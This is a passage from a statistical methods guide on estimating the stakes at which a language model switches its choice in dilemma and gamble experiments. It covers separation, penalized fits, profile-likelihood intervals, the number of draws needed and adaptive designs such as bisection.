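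For the graded set, the share at $1,000 is 0.5, and its 95% Wilson interval (a standard choice for proportions from small samples) is 0.24 to 0.76. The global limits are about $185, where the upper edge of the band crosses 0.5, and about $5,400, where the lower edge does. The curve rises by 0.4 per gap near $1,000, so the Wilson interval's half-width of 0.26 corresponds to about 0.66 of a gap, which gives a local interval of about $220 to $4,600. Oron and Flournoy use the ordering of the levels to narrow the intervals for the shares, so their software would give somewhat tighter limits. A nonparametric bootstrap of the crossing gives about $320 to $3,200, but Oron and Flournoy cite an earlier argument that the bootstrap is inadequate for isotonic regression.

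In their simulations of logistic curves with 40 answers, the local 90% intervals had 95% coverage and existed in 96% of experiments. The global 90% intervals had 98% coverage but existed in only 70% of experiments, because in the rest one edge of the band never crossed the target probability within the ladder. Both kinds had coverage above 90%, so they are wider than necessary when the curve is smooth.

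On staircase curves, coverage fell as the data grew. With 80 answers it was 74% for local intervals and 69% for global ones, well below the nominal 90%. The bands had narrowed around straight lines that didn't follow the jumps between levels. Oron and Flournoy describe such curves as pathological and rare in dose-response studies. But if a language model has position bias, averaging over the two option orders can turn two sharp switches into a staircase with a flat stretch at one half, which analysing the orders separately avoids.

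The *Vignette for the cir Package* recommends the package for any yes–no data with an expected upward trend, however the researcher collected them. The intervals are less dependable when the levels depend on earlier answers. In Oron and Flournoy's simulations of one such design, local intervals for logistic curves had 80% coverage with 20 answers and 92% with 80.

### Local linear fitting

Drawing straight lines between levels uses only the data on either side of the crossing. Local linear fitting also uses levels further away, without assuming one formula for the whole ladder. At each value of x, it fits a straight line to the log-odds, weighting nearby levels most, and keeps only the line's height at that x. Repeating this along the ladder traces a smooth curve, and the indifference point is where the curve crosses a probability of one half.

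A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fade with distance. A very wide bandwidth weights all levels equally, which gives the ordinary logistic fit, while a very narrow one produces a curve that follows the noise in the data. The bandwidth can be chosen by cross-validation, which leaves out part of the data, predicts it from the rest, and keeps the bandwidth that predicts best.

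Kamila Żychaluk and David Foster advocated the local method in 2009. They fitted it and several standard curves to seven data sets from vision and hearing experiments, and found that it was often better and never worse. One data set came from listeners who had to detect a gap of 2 to 8 milliseconds in a burst of noise, with only 12 trials at each duration. The University of Manchester's website about the method, *Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, warns that the wrong standard curve can give misleading results, whereas the local method assumes only that the true curve is smooth.

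A demonstration on the University of Manchester site uses 104 trials in which a person reported whether a flash was visible, with 3 to 20 trials at each of ten intensities. The share of flashes reported visible sometimes falls as intensity rises at the low end, and it reaches only 90% at the highest intensity, so the untrimmed Spearman–Kärber method would need an extra assumption. The local fit estimates the 50% point at 0.9745 with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.0558, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 1.08. Isotonic regression with linear interpolation gives almost the same estimate, 0.986.

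Marin-Franch, Zychaluk and Foster's *Model-Free Estimation of a Psychometric Function*, the current R package, also provides confidence intervals for the threshold and slope. In the demonstration, every bootstrap replicate reuses the bandwidth chosen for the original data, so the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty in that choice. A researcher can include this uncertainty by selecting the bandwidth again in each replicate.

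The graded set is too small for this method to add much. Because the set is symmetric, the crossing is at $1,000 whatever the bandwidth, and five levels provide very little data for cross-validation. The method is much better suited to a ladder with 100 levels, like the one Cedro and colleagues used. But if a model switches abruptly between two neighbouring amounts, the smoothness assumption fails and the fit spreads the jump over a distance that depends on the bandwidth.

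## Models that almost always give the same answer

The step set comes from a model that kept the secret in all 30 draws at $10, $100 and $1,000, and revealed it in all 20 draws at $10,000 and $100,000. Its threshold is almost certainly between $1,000 and $10,000, but the answers don't show where in that range. Even so, several of the usual methods give either an estimate of exactly $3,162 with no uncertainty or an interval that is too narrow.

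### The step set under each method

A logistic curve with a slope of 5 and a threshold of $3,162, the middle of the gap on the log scale, gives the 50 answers a combined probability of 0.20. With the same threshold, the probability is 0.87 for a slope of 10 and 0.999 for a slope of 20. A steeper curve always fits better, so maximum likelihood has no best finite slope. In the limit the curve becomes a vertical step, which fits perfectly anywhere between $1,000 and $10,000. The delta method and Fieller's method both need a finite slope with a standard error, so neither gives an interval.

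The Spearman–Kärber method places the whole rise of the curve at the midpoint of the gap, which gives an indifference point of $3,162 with an estimated variance of zero. In the nonparametric bootstrap, every replicate is a copy of the original data. The parametric bootstrap also reproduces the original data, because the fitted probabilities are practically 0 and 1.

Isotonic regression also gives $3,162, and the "global" interval of Oron and Flournoy runs from about $2,000 to $4,900. Both limits come from drawing straight lines across a gap with no data, so the interval is less reliable than it looks.

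The profile likelihood handles the step set correctly. For any threshold inside the gap, a steep enough curve fits perfectly, so the deviance is zero. If the threshold were $1,000 or less, the model would break the confidence at $1,000 at least half the time, and n "keep" answers in a row there would have a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The deviance would therefore be at least

2 × n × ln 2,

which is 13.9 for ten draws. The same argument rules out thresholds of $10,000 or more. The cutoff for a 95% interval is 3.84, and three draws are enough to exceed it, with a deviance of 4.16. Two draws give only 2.77, and the interval would then run from about $780 to $12,800. With three or more draws at each of the two bordering levels, the interval is exactly the gap.

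| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of the gap covered (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with delta or Fieller | anything from $1,000 to $10,000 | none | – |
| Spearman–Kärber | $3,162 | zero width | 0% |
| Bootstrap | $3,162 | zero width | 0% |
| Isotonic regression, "global" interval | $3,162 | $2,000 to $4,900 | 38% |
| Profile likelihood | anything from $1,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 100% |

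More draws at the same levels can't narrow the profile interval for the threshold. A thousand unanimous answers at $1,000 and another thousand at $10,000 would still fit every threshold in between equally well. Only testing a level between those two would narrow the interval. Extra draws do raise the lower limit of the slope's profile interval, from about 4.6 with ten draws per level to about 7.9 with fifty, but the interval has no upper limit in either case.

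The estimate of $3,162 depends on the researcher's choice of ladder. Suppose the model really switches at $1,500. On the usual ladder, the answers change between $1,000 and $10,000, and the midpoint is $3,162. On a ladder of $20, $200, $2,000 and $20,000, they change between $200 and $2,000, and the midpoint is about $630. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, although the model is the same and every answer is consistent.

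### Complete and quasi-complete separation

The standard account of this problem is by Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*. They distinguished three patterns, which are easy to recognise on a ladder with one varied quantity:

- **Complete separation.** Every "keep" is at lower stakes than every "break", as in the step set. The slope is infinite, and the threshold can be anywhere in the gap.
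- **Quasi-complete separation.** One level has both kinds of answer, and all the others are unanimous in the expected direction, as in 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The slope is again infinite, but the best-fitting threshold is exactly the mixed level, here $1,000.
- **Overlap.** At least one "break" occurs at lower stakes than some "keep", as in the graded set. The estimates are finite, except in the rare case where the fitted slope is zero.

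Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, work through these patterns for drug trials with a single dose variable. They warn that in the quasi-complete case the usual formula gives the threshold an interval of zero length, which isn't justified because the best-fitting slope is at the edge of its possible range. The profile likelihood still works, and for counts of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 it gives an interval of about $540 to $1,850.

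Vågerö and Sundberg also list a case in which all the answers are the same. If a model keeps the secret at every level, its threshold may be above $100,000, or it may have no threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave answers of this kind in the pain game. Vågerö and Sundberg advise adding levels in the direction where the response should change.

Separation often happens by chance in small samples. Vågerö and Sundberg calculated that, with three doses at the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the true curve, separation would make the slope estimate infinite in 12.2% of experiments with ten subjects per dose, 1.5% with 20, and 0.003% with 50. *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod* (Pin, Bretz and colleagues, 2025) simulated a trial of an ineffective drug and found separation in 18% of data sets with 49 patients, 3.4% with 98, and none with 490.

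Statistical advice about separation is usually written for data that separated by chance. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* says that analysts don't normally believe a variable predicts the outcome perfectly in the whole population, so they attribute separation to random variation. With a language model, perfect prediction is a realistic possibility. If the model's choice curve is a step, the data will stay separated however many draws the researcher takes.

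Standard software can find no evidence of an effect when the answers follow a step curve. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strength of American basketball teams from the results of 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength was minus infinity. The software gave no warning and reported −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. A test based on those numbers found no evidence that the two teams differed, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17. The same test on the step set would find no evidence that the stakes matter, even though they predict every answer.

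### What penalties and priors add

Penalizing the fit keeps the slope finite, but with separated data the size of the slope then comes from the penalty.

For the step set, Firth's penalty gives a slope of about 6. With n draws per level, the fitted probability of breaking the confidence at $1,000 is very close to 0.5 / (n + 1), or 4.5% with ten draws. Adding half a "break" and half a "keep" to the ten real answers would give the same figure. The slope would be about 9 with 50 unanimous draws per level and about 15 with 1,000. It keeps rising because the added half-answers matter less as real answers accumulate.

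Kosmidis and Firth proved that this penalty always gives finite estimates in logistic regression, as long as no explanatory variable is redundant. They also showed that it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes the same pull and notes that SAS, Stata and R all offer the method. In Bayesian terms, Firth's penalty is the Jeffreys prior. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data.

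Ridge regression subtracts (λ/2) × slope² from the log-likelihood, for a λ that the researcher chooses. This is equivalent to a normal prior for the slope with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. On the step set, the estimated slope is about 13 with λ = 0.001, 5.7 with λ = 0.1 and 2.7 with λ = 1. The estimate also depends on the unit of the stakes. With the stakes in natural logarithms instead of base-10 logarithms and λ still at 0.1, the slope per tenfold increase would be 8.3 instead of 5.7. With Firth's penalty, the estimate per tenfold increase doesn't depend on the unit.

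Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* explains why this can fail here. With no penalty, a separated fit can predict the left-out answers perfectly, so cross-validation may give λ = 0, which makes the slope infinite again.

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, proposed a default prior that needs no tuning. They rescale each continuous variable to a standard deviation of 0.5 and give its coefficient a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. With this prior, the most probable slope for the step set is about 7. They justify the scale on the grounds that a change in one input rarely moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. That may be true of voting or illness, but when a language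 model has a step curve, its probability changes that much within one gap.

The heavy tails can also leave the average slope undefined. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* that, under independent Cauchy priors, the slope has no average over the posterior distribution (the prior updated by the data) if the variable separates the answers at its own zero point. Gelman and colleagues recommend centring each variable, which puts zero at $1,000 on the step set's ladder. Every "keep" is then at zero or below and every "break" is above it, so the average slope doesn't exist. It does exist if zero is at $1, as in plain log dollars. Ghosh and colleagues recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal.

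Penalties also affect the interval for the threshold, which matters more for an exchange rate. Fitting the step set with Firth's penalty and applying the delta method gives $3,162, with an interval of about $1,400 to $7,000. With 50 draws per level, the interval shrinks to about $1,900 to $5,200. The additional answers were all unanimous and came from the same levels, so they provide no information about where in the gap the model switches. The interval shrinks because the penalized slope rises, and the formula divides by the slope. If the true switching point is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap on the log scale, the first interval contains it 69% of the time and the second 43%.

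The penalized interval for the slope has a similar fault. For the step set, the Wald interval runs from about 1.9 to 10.2. A model with a true slope of 20 and a threshold in the middle of the gap would produce the step set in more than 99.9% of experiments, and the interval would miss the true slope in all of those. Kosmidis and Firth point out that this is unavoidable. A given design can produce only finitely many data sets, and therefore finitely many intervals, so a large enough coefficient lies outside all of them at any confidence level. This also applies to penalized profile intervals.

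Vågerö and Sundberg's general objection is that a prior acts like extra observations and might "hide the lack of information in the data themselves." They would instead continue the experiment with more subjects and more dose levels. A penalty is still useful when software needs a finite slope, for example to fit many dilemmas at once, but the interval for the threshold should come from the unpenalized profile likelihood.

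### What a unanimous level shows

Ten identical answers don't prove that the model would never answer differently. If the true probability of breaking the confidence at $1,000 is p, the chance of ten "keep" answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n unanimous draws it is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 0 "break" answers out of 10, the limit is 26%. After 0 out of 50 it is 6%, and after 0 out of 299 it is 1%. These limits are exact and require independent draws, but they don't assume a curve. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) uses them to argue that a finite run of identical answers can support a claim such as "below 1%", but never a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Chang adds that the number of draws must be fixed in advance for these limits to hold.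 A researcher who keeps sampling until the run looks convincing needs a confidence sequence, which gives intervals that remain valid whenever sampling stops.

The limits also provide a check on the profile interval. The probability of breaking the confidence is at most 26% at $1,000 and at least 74% at $10,000, so any rising curve that meets both limits, logistic or not, crosses 50% between those two amounts.

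When all three draws at a level give the same answer, the upper limit on the probability of the other answer is 63%. This is above 50%, so the crossing might be outside the gap. The cutoff of 3.84 comes from large-sample theory and is too lenient for so few draws. If the true threshold were exactly $1,000, all three answers there would be "keep" in 12.5% of experiments. With five draws, this falls to 3.1%.

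A single stray answer can greatly change the estimated threshold and its interval. Suppose that the step set had one "keep" at $10,000, so that the counts were 0, 0, 0, 9 and 10. The data would be quasi-completely separated, and the best-fitting threshold, which could have been anywhere in the gap, would be exactly $10,000. The profile interval would narrow to about $2,300 to $10,000, because on a logistic curve, occasional "keep" answers at $10,000 suggest that the threshold is close to that amount. If the stray answer was a lapse, the narrower interval is unjustified.

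### Step curves in current models

Mikaelson, Adragna and their co-authors ran into all of these issues in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, published in November 2026. They report that the choice curves of most frontier models have become step-shaped, whereas people usually switch gradually. To classify a curve, they measured how wide a range it takes for the probability of choosing the sure payment to rise from 25% to 75%, which is 2 × ln 3 / slope. They counted the switch as gradual if that range was at least one gap wide. They also allowed for the order of the options, so that position bias would not look like a gradual switch. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several of the 21 scenarios, and the other models rarely or never did.

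Even the graded set is slightly too steep to count as gradual by this measure, because its range is 0.92 of a gap. A wide gap can make a fairly gradual curve look sharp.

To estimate an indifference point, Mikaelson and colleagues rescale the ladder to 0–1 and fit a logistic curve with a small ridge penalty of 0.001. They argue that the threshold, as a ratio of two coefficients, stays identified even when the coefficients are poorly determined. This is only partly true under complete separation, where the answers place the threshold within a gap between rungs and the penalty selects a point near the middle of that gap. They use profile-likelihood intervals because these remain defined and widen when the data are nearly separated.

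In one set of experiments, the models chose between a sure payment and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and the sure payments were one token apart. The models chose for themselves, for a human or for another AI. These are some of the estimated indifference points, with 95% profile intervals:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) |
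| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.48 (9.28 to 9.62) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.10 (8.93 to 9.26) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 (9.35 to 9.65) | 8.34 (8.03 to 8.65) | 9.58 (9.42 to 9.77) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 (8.96 to 9.20) | 7.98 (7.86 to 8.11) | 9.48 (9.01 to 9.63) |

The entry 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) appears in 10 of the 27 cells of the full table, across five models. An abrupt switch in a model's answers between 9 and 10 tokens produces this entry. The estimate is the midpoint of the gap, and the interval covers the gap except for 0.02 at each end, which probably comes from the numerical search. GLM-5.2 has the same estimate when choosing for itself, but its interval is less than a third as wide. Its answers must have been less consistent near the threshold, which allows a fitted curve to locate a point inside the gap.

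An estimate of 9.50 is consistent with risk neutrality, so it shouldn't be read as a slight dislike of risk. At 10 tokens, the sure payment equals the gamble's expected value, its average payoff. A model that compares expected values and takes the sure payment in a tie would switch at exactly 10, but its estimate on this ladder would be 9.50. If it chose the gamble in a tie, the estimate would be 10.50. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat an estimate of about 9.5 as risk neutral. Sure payments of 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 and so on would have avoided the tie and put the midpoint at 10.

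### Why a smoothed bootstrap is too narrow

The same paper uses bootstrap intervals to compare pairs of cells, for example to see whether a model becomes more cautious when its tokens will buy computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same step curve with and without such consequences, and the reported difference between its indifference points is −0.00 tokens, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.16. But each of the two thresholds could be anywhere between 9 and 10, so the true difference could be almost anything from −1 to 1, and the bootstrap interval is only about one-sixth as wide as it should be.

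Resampling unanimous answers would give an interval of zero width. When measuring how stable a model's answers are, Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this by moving each observed share slightly towards 50% before simulating new answers. They describe the bootstrap for the differences in less detail, but it probably includes a similar step, since two identical step curves would otherwise show no variation.

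To estimate the effect, suppose that a hypothetical ladder has eleven levels with 50 draws each, and that smoothing adds one answer of each kind to every level. The rarer answer then has a probability of 1/52 at each level, so a simulated experiment contains about ten or eleven rare answers. By the Spearman–Kärber formula, each one moves the threshold by 1/50 of a token, up or down depending on which side of the threshold it is on. These shifts partly cancel, so the standard deviation is about 0.064 tokens for one threshold and 0.091 for the difference between two. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore about ±0.18 tokens, close to the published one.

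All of this variation comes from the stray answers that the smoothing introduced. The simulated thresholds cluster around 9.5 because the simulation never includes a clean switch at, say, 9.1. Taking more draws makes the problem worse. With 500 per level, the same calculation gives ±0.018 tokens, although the gap is still one token wide.

The same caution applies to the paper's stability scores. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's standard deviation of 0.002 tokens doesn't mean that the experiment located the model's threshold to within 0.002 tokens.

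Mikaelson and colleagues take the ladder's resolution into account elsewhere. Their charts of these differences shade one gap on either side of zero, and they test the answers separately to decide whether a shift is larger than noise. When both curves are steps in the same gap, the shaded band is a better guide to the uncertainty than the bootstrap interval.

### A sharp preference or a rule

A step curve might come from a model that weighs the two options and has a very definite view of their relative value, or from a model that follows a simple rule. In the token gambles, an obvious rule is to calculate the gamble's expected value and choose whichever option is worth more. A model following this rule would switch sharply without having any particular attitude to risk.

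Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the gamble and checking whether the switch follows the expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with 16 gambles that had no story attached. The expected values ranged from $4 to $200, and the payoffs were close together in some gambles and far apart in others. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched just below the expected value every time, as the rule predicts.

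The models' written reasoning also fits this explanation. Among draws where the model chose the option with the higher expected value, the share in which it ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Most of the older models also calculated expected values, but they more often let the scenario override the result. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not show what caused a choice.

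The rule doesn't cover every case, even for the same model. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average but accepted about 8% less than the expected value for one worth $10 million. The levels were 2.5% of the expected value apart, close enough to detect the change. In a scenario about a pension fund, models sometimes calculated the fund's expected value after ten years of compound growth instead of its average annual return, which can change the level at which they switch.

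Other rules don't involve expected values. When a bad outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, some models appeared to treat avoiding it as an absolute requirement, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their answers. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that in vaguer scenarios, a model may decide separately in each answer whether to maximize the quantity or show restraint. A mixture of two sharp rules would look like a gradual curve, so a gradual curve doesn't prove that a model is weighing the options carefully either.

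For the confidence dilemma, the step set might mean that the model values the secret at a definite amount, such as $4,000. It might equally mean that the model follows a rule such as "reveal the secret if the loss is serious" and counts any five-figure loss as serious. To find out which, a researcher could say that the stranger is a millionaire, or that the loss is the stranger's entire savings. A model that weighs the harm should switch at a higher amount for the millionaire, while a model that follows a rule about the size of the number would switch at the same amount as before. On the usual ladder, though, all 50 answers would stay the same if the switch moved from $2,000 to $8,000, so the researcher would first need to add levels between $1,000 and $10,000.

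## How many draws each stakes level needs

When a model's answers change gradually with the stakes, as in the graded set, more draws per level narrow the interval for the indifference point. A researcher can estimate how many to take from the slope of the curve, the spacing of the ladder and the precision the study needs. When the answers switch abruptly, as in the step set, extra draws should go to new levels instead. Researchers seldom know which kind of curve a model has before seeing some answers, so a small pilot is a useful first step.

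### A planning rule for an evenly spaced ladder

For a threshold near the middle of the ladder, the delta method gives

Var(threshold) = 1 / (slope² × sum of the weights),

where each level's weight is n × P × (1 − P). Before the experiment, the researcher doesn't know what the probabilities at the levels will be, but a property of the logistic curve gives the approximate sum anyway. The curve's steepness at any point is slope × P × (1 − P). Over a ladder that spans the whole curve, the steepness adds up to the total rise, which is 1, so the area under P × (1 − P) is 1 / slope. Evenly spaced levels cut this area into strips one gap wide. The values of P × (1 − P) at the levels therefore add up to about 1 / (slope × spacing), and the variance becomes

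Var(threshold) ≈ spacing / (slope × n).

Solving for the number of draws per level gives the planning rule:

n ≈ spacing / (slope × SE²).

For the graded set, the spacing is 1, the unrounded slope is 2.395 and n is 10, so the rule gives a variance of 0.0418. The full formula gives 0.0416.

If a 95% interval is to extend by a factor F on either side of the estimate, the standard error must be log10(F) / 1.96. With tenfold spacing and a slope of 2.4, the rule gives these numbers:

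| Factor each way | Interval around $1,000 | Standard error | Draws per level | Total for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 to $2,000 | 0.154 | 18 | 90 |
| 1.5 | $670 to $1,500 | 0.090 | 52 | 260 |
| 1.25 | $800 to $1,250 | 0.049 | 171 | 855 |

Halving the width of an interval on the log scale takes four times as many draws. A curve half as steep takes twice as many draws for the same precision, so it's safer to plan with a low guess for the slope. These numbers are for a single prompt. Beyond a few dozen draws per level, it's often better to test more wordings of the prompt than to add draws.

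Comparing two models' thresholds takes more draws than estimating one. Suppose one model's true threshold is twice the other's, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error of the difference must be about log10(2) / 2.8, or 0.107, which requires a standard error of 0.076 for each threshold. By the rule, that takes about 73 draws per stakes level for each model, and with 18 the researcher would usually miss the difference.

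The same reasoning gives a rule for the slope:

Var(slope) / slope² ≈ 0.30 × slope × spacing / n.

For the graded set, this predicts a relative standard error of 27%, compared with 28% from the full formula. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 73 draws per level. A study comparing how sharply models switch therefore needs far more data than one that only estimates each threshold to within a factor of two.

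### More levels or more draws

Both rules depend on n and the spacing only through their ratio, which is the number of draws per tenfold increase in stakes, so halving both the spacing and the draws per level barely changes the precision. For stakes from $10 to $100,000, the standard error of the graded set's threshold would be 0.205 with nine levels of five draws each, compared with 0.204 with five levels of ten draws each.

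The finer ladder is usually better because it narrows the gap in which a step curve's threshold could lie and shows more of the curve's shape. The main reason to repeat draws at one level is that some checks need a reliable estimate of the share at that level.

The rule assumes that the curve rises gradually enough for several levels to fall within the rise. This holds well when slope × spacing is no more than about 4, meaning the odds of "break" grow by a factor of at most 55 from one level to the next. At that limit, the variance can be about 15% higher or lower than the rule predicts, depending on where the threshold falls between levels. For the graded set, the error is at most about 1%.

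The rule fails when the curve is steep and the levels are far apart. With a slope of 10, levels tenfold apart and ten draws at each level, the rule predicts a standard error of 0.10. The full formula gives 0.063 if the threshold is at one of the levels and 0.27 if it is midway between two. Even the second figure means little, because 87% of such experiments would produce separated data, which have no finite slope estimate.

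The rule also needs a ladder that extends well past the threshold on both sides. For the earlier model with a threshold of about $97,000, near the top of the ladder, the rule gives a standard error of 0.20 and the delta method gives 0.25. The profile likelihood interval extends much further upwards than an interval based on either standard error.

### Where to put the draws

An even ladder spends many of its draws on levels where the answer is nearly certain. The table shows what 50 draws would achieve under other placements if the graded set's fitted curve were the true one:

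| Placement of 50 draws | Standard error of threshold | Factor each way | Relative standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each at $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 | 0.204 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 10 each at $100, $316, $1,000, $3,162 and $10,000 | 0.152 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 25 each at $227 and $4,410 | 0.155 | 2.0 | 24% |
| 10 each at $10, $32, $100, $316 and $1,000 | 0.238 | 2.9 | 38% |
| All 50 at $1,000 | 0.118 | 1.7 | no estimate |

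Putting all 50 draws at the threshold gives the smallest standard error, and an even ladder would need about 150 draws to match it. But the researcher would have to know the threshold in advance, and the draws would provide no information about the slope. If the researcher guessed wrong and put all 50 draws at $3,000, the model would break the confidence in about 76% of them. That share fits a threshold of $1,000 with a slope of 2.4 and a threshold of $333 with a slope of 1.2 equally well.

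The two-level design in the third row minimizes the joint uncertainty of the threshold and slope. It uses the stakes levels at which the model breaks the confidence about 18% and 82% of the time. It also depends on knowing the curve beforehand. With only two levels, some logistic curve fits any pair of shares perfectly, so a lopsided curve or a lapse rate would go undetected. Five levels closer together, as in the second row, are almost as precise and far less fragile.

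A ladder that stops at the threshold, as in the fourth row, does worse than the original on both measures. This fits Wichmann and Hill's bootstrap simulations, in which the two placements with no level near the top of the curve gave the least dependable threshold intervals. In their task, guessing made answers near the bottom less informative, whereas the confidence dilemma needs levels on both sides of the threshold.

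### A pilot and a second stage

A researcher can get most of the benefit of good placement by running the experiment in two stages. The first is a coarse ladder with a few draws per level, for example three at each of the five usual amounts. The second stage depends on the result:

- If the model gives the same answer at every level, the ladder should be extended in the direction where the answer might change.
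- If some level has mixed answers, the remaining draws should go to closely spaced levels around the crossing.
- If the answers switch cleanly from one level to the next, the researcher should search inside that gap.

Suppose the model has the graded set's curve and the total is still 50 draws. The pilot uses 15, which leaves 35, or seven at each of five new levels spaced by a factor of about three. If these levels are centred on the true threshold, the standard error from both stages together is 0.163. If the pilot result puts the centre off by a factor of three, the standard error rises only to 0.172. A single even ladder would need 70 or more draws to match this precision.

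Three draws per level are enough to find the right region but not to identify the type of curve. A model with the graded set's curve would show a clean switch in about one pilot in seven. In those cases, the second stage would usually produce mixed answers.

The final analysis should include the pilot's draws. The likelihood formula is the same whether the researcher fixed the levels in advance or chose them after seeing earlier answers, so the profile likelihood calculation doesn't change. The interval's coverage might change in small experiments, which the researcher can check by simulating the whole two-stage procedure.

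*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used a similar plan to find how strongly a model's internal activations had to be changed for it to switch options at a chosen point in a lottery or bargaining game. The researchers first tried a coarse grid of steering strengths to find a promising region, then repeatedly halved the remaining range until the result was within a fixed tolerance.

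### Bisecting a step

Repeated halving, or bisection, is the natural method for a step curve. The researcher tests the middle of the gap on the log scale, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Suppose the model behind the step set really switches at $4,000:

| Amount tested | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| $3,162 | keep | $3,162 to $10,000 |
| $5,623 | break | $3,162 to $5,623 |
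| $4,217 | break | $3,162 to $4,217 |
| $3,652 | keep | $3,652 to $4,217 |

Bisecting a tenfold gap four times on a log scale narrows it to a factor of 1.15. With five draws at each amount, the search takes 20 draws, and the midpoint of the final range, about $3,920, is within 8% of every amount in that range. Testing evenly spaced levels at the same resolution would require 15 new levels inside the gap, or 75 draws. Bisection also tends to avoid round numbers, which some models treat differently.

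Bisection never returns to a range it has ruled out, so it can't recover from a wrong step. On the graded set's curve, where the threshold is $1,000, the model would keep the secret at $3,162 in 23% of draws. Relying on one answer there would give a 23% chance of confining the rest of the search to amounts that are too high. Taking the majority of five answers reduces the risk to 9%. If the answers at a midpoint are mixed, it's better to stop halving, add a few levels around that point and fit a curve.

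*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied bisection to 27 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. For each choice, it held the immediate reward and the delay fixed and searched, in up to 20 steps, for the delayed amount at which the model changed its answer. At that amount, the model's implied discount rate is (delayed amount / immediate amount − 1) / delay. If the model still preferred the immediate reward when the delayed one was 20 times as large, the trial counted as having no boundary.

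Twenty halvings would narrow a search from $50 to $1,000 to a range less than a tenth of a cent wide, which can suggest far more precision than the answers support. The result could be accurate if the model switches its choice abruptly at one amount. But if its choice probabilities change gradually, the later steps would all be close to the threshold, where each answer is nearly a coin toss, and a second search would probably end somewhere else. The study kept the full sequence of amounts and choices for each trial, which helps to show whether a model was consistent. Repeating the search several times would measure the noise directly.

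Probabilistic bisection tolerates wrong answers. It assigns a probability to every possible threshold and always tests the median. If the researcher assumes that each answer points in the right direction 75% of the time, a "keep" raises the probability that the threshold is above the tested value from 50% to 75%, and the next test is at the new median. The method never rules out a range completely, so later answers can correct an early mistake. The standard method assumes that answers are equally reliable everywhere, but on a choice curve they become less reliable near the threshold.

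*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used this algorithm to find the steering strength at which a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Exact calibration was difficult because individual scores were mostly very high or very low. The target strength also differed a lot between steered features, so each feature needed its own search.

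### Adaptive methods

Psychophysicists have developed methods that use all earlier answers to choose each level. The psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, starts with a grid of candidate curves, each with its own threshold, slope and probability. Before each trial, the software calculates the expected uncertainty about which curve is correct after an answer at each possible level. It tests the level with the lowest expected uncertainty, then uses the answer to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

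The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit when two candidates are equally likely. Suppose the only candidates are thresholds of $1,000 and $10,000, both with a slope of 2.4. A draw at $3,162 would leave an expected entropy of 0.78 bits, because either answer makes one candidate about three times as likely as the other. A draw at $1,000 would leave 0.84 bits. A draw at $10 would leave almost the full bit, because the model would keep the secret under both candidates. The method would therefore choose $3,162.

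QUEST+, by Andrew Watson, extends this approach to curves with more parameters and questions with more than two answers. Psi-marginal, by Nicolaas Prins, also estimates quantities such as the lapse rate, but uses trials to learn about them only when that helps estimate the parameters of interest. In newer methods, a neural network learns from simulated experiments how to choose levels, which avoids long calculations between trials. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a network that can change which parameters it targets during use. It mostly tested levels near the threshold when estimating the threshold and slope, and extreme levels when estimating the guessing and lapse rates. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) compares a later network with ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal, and scores all of them on their joint error for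 the threshold and slope.

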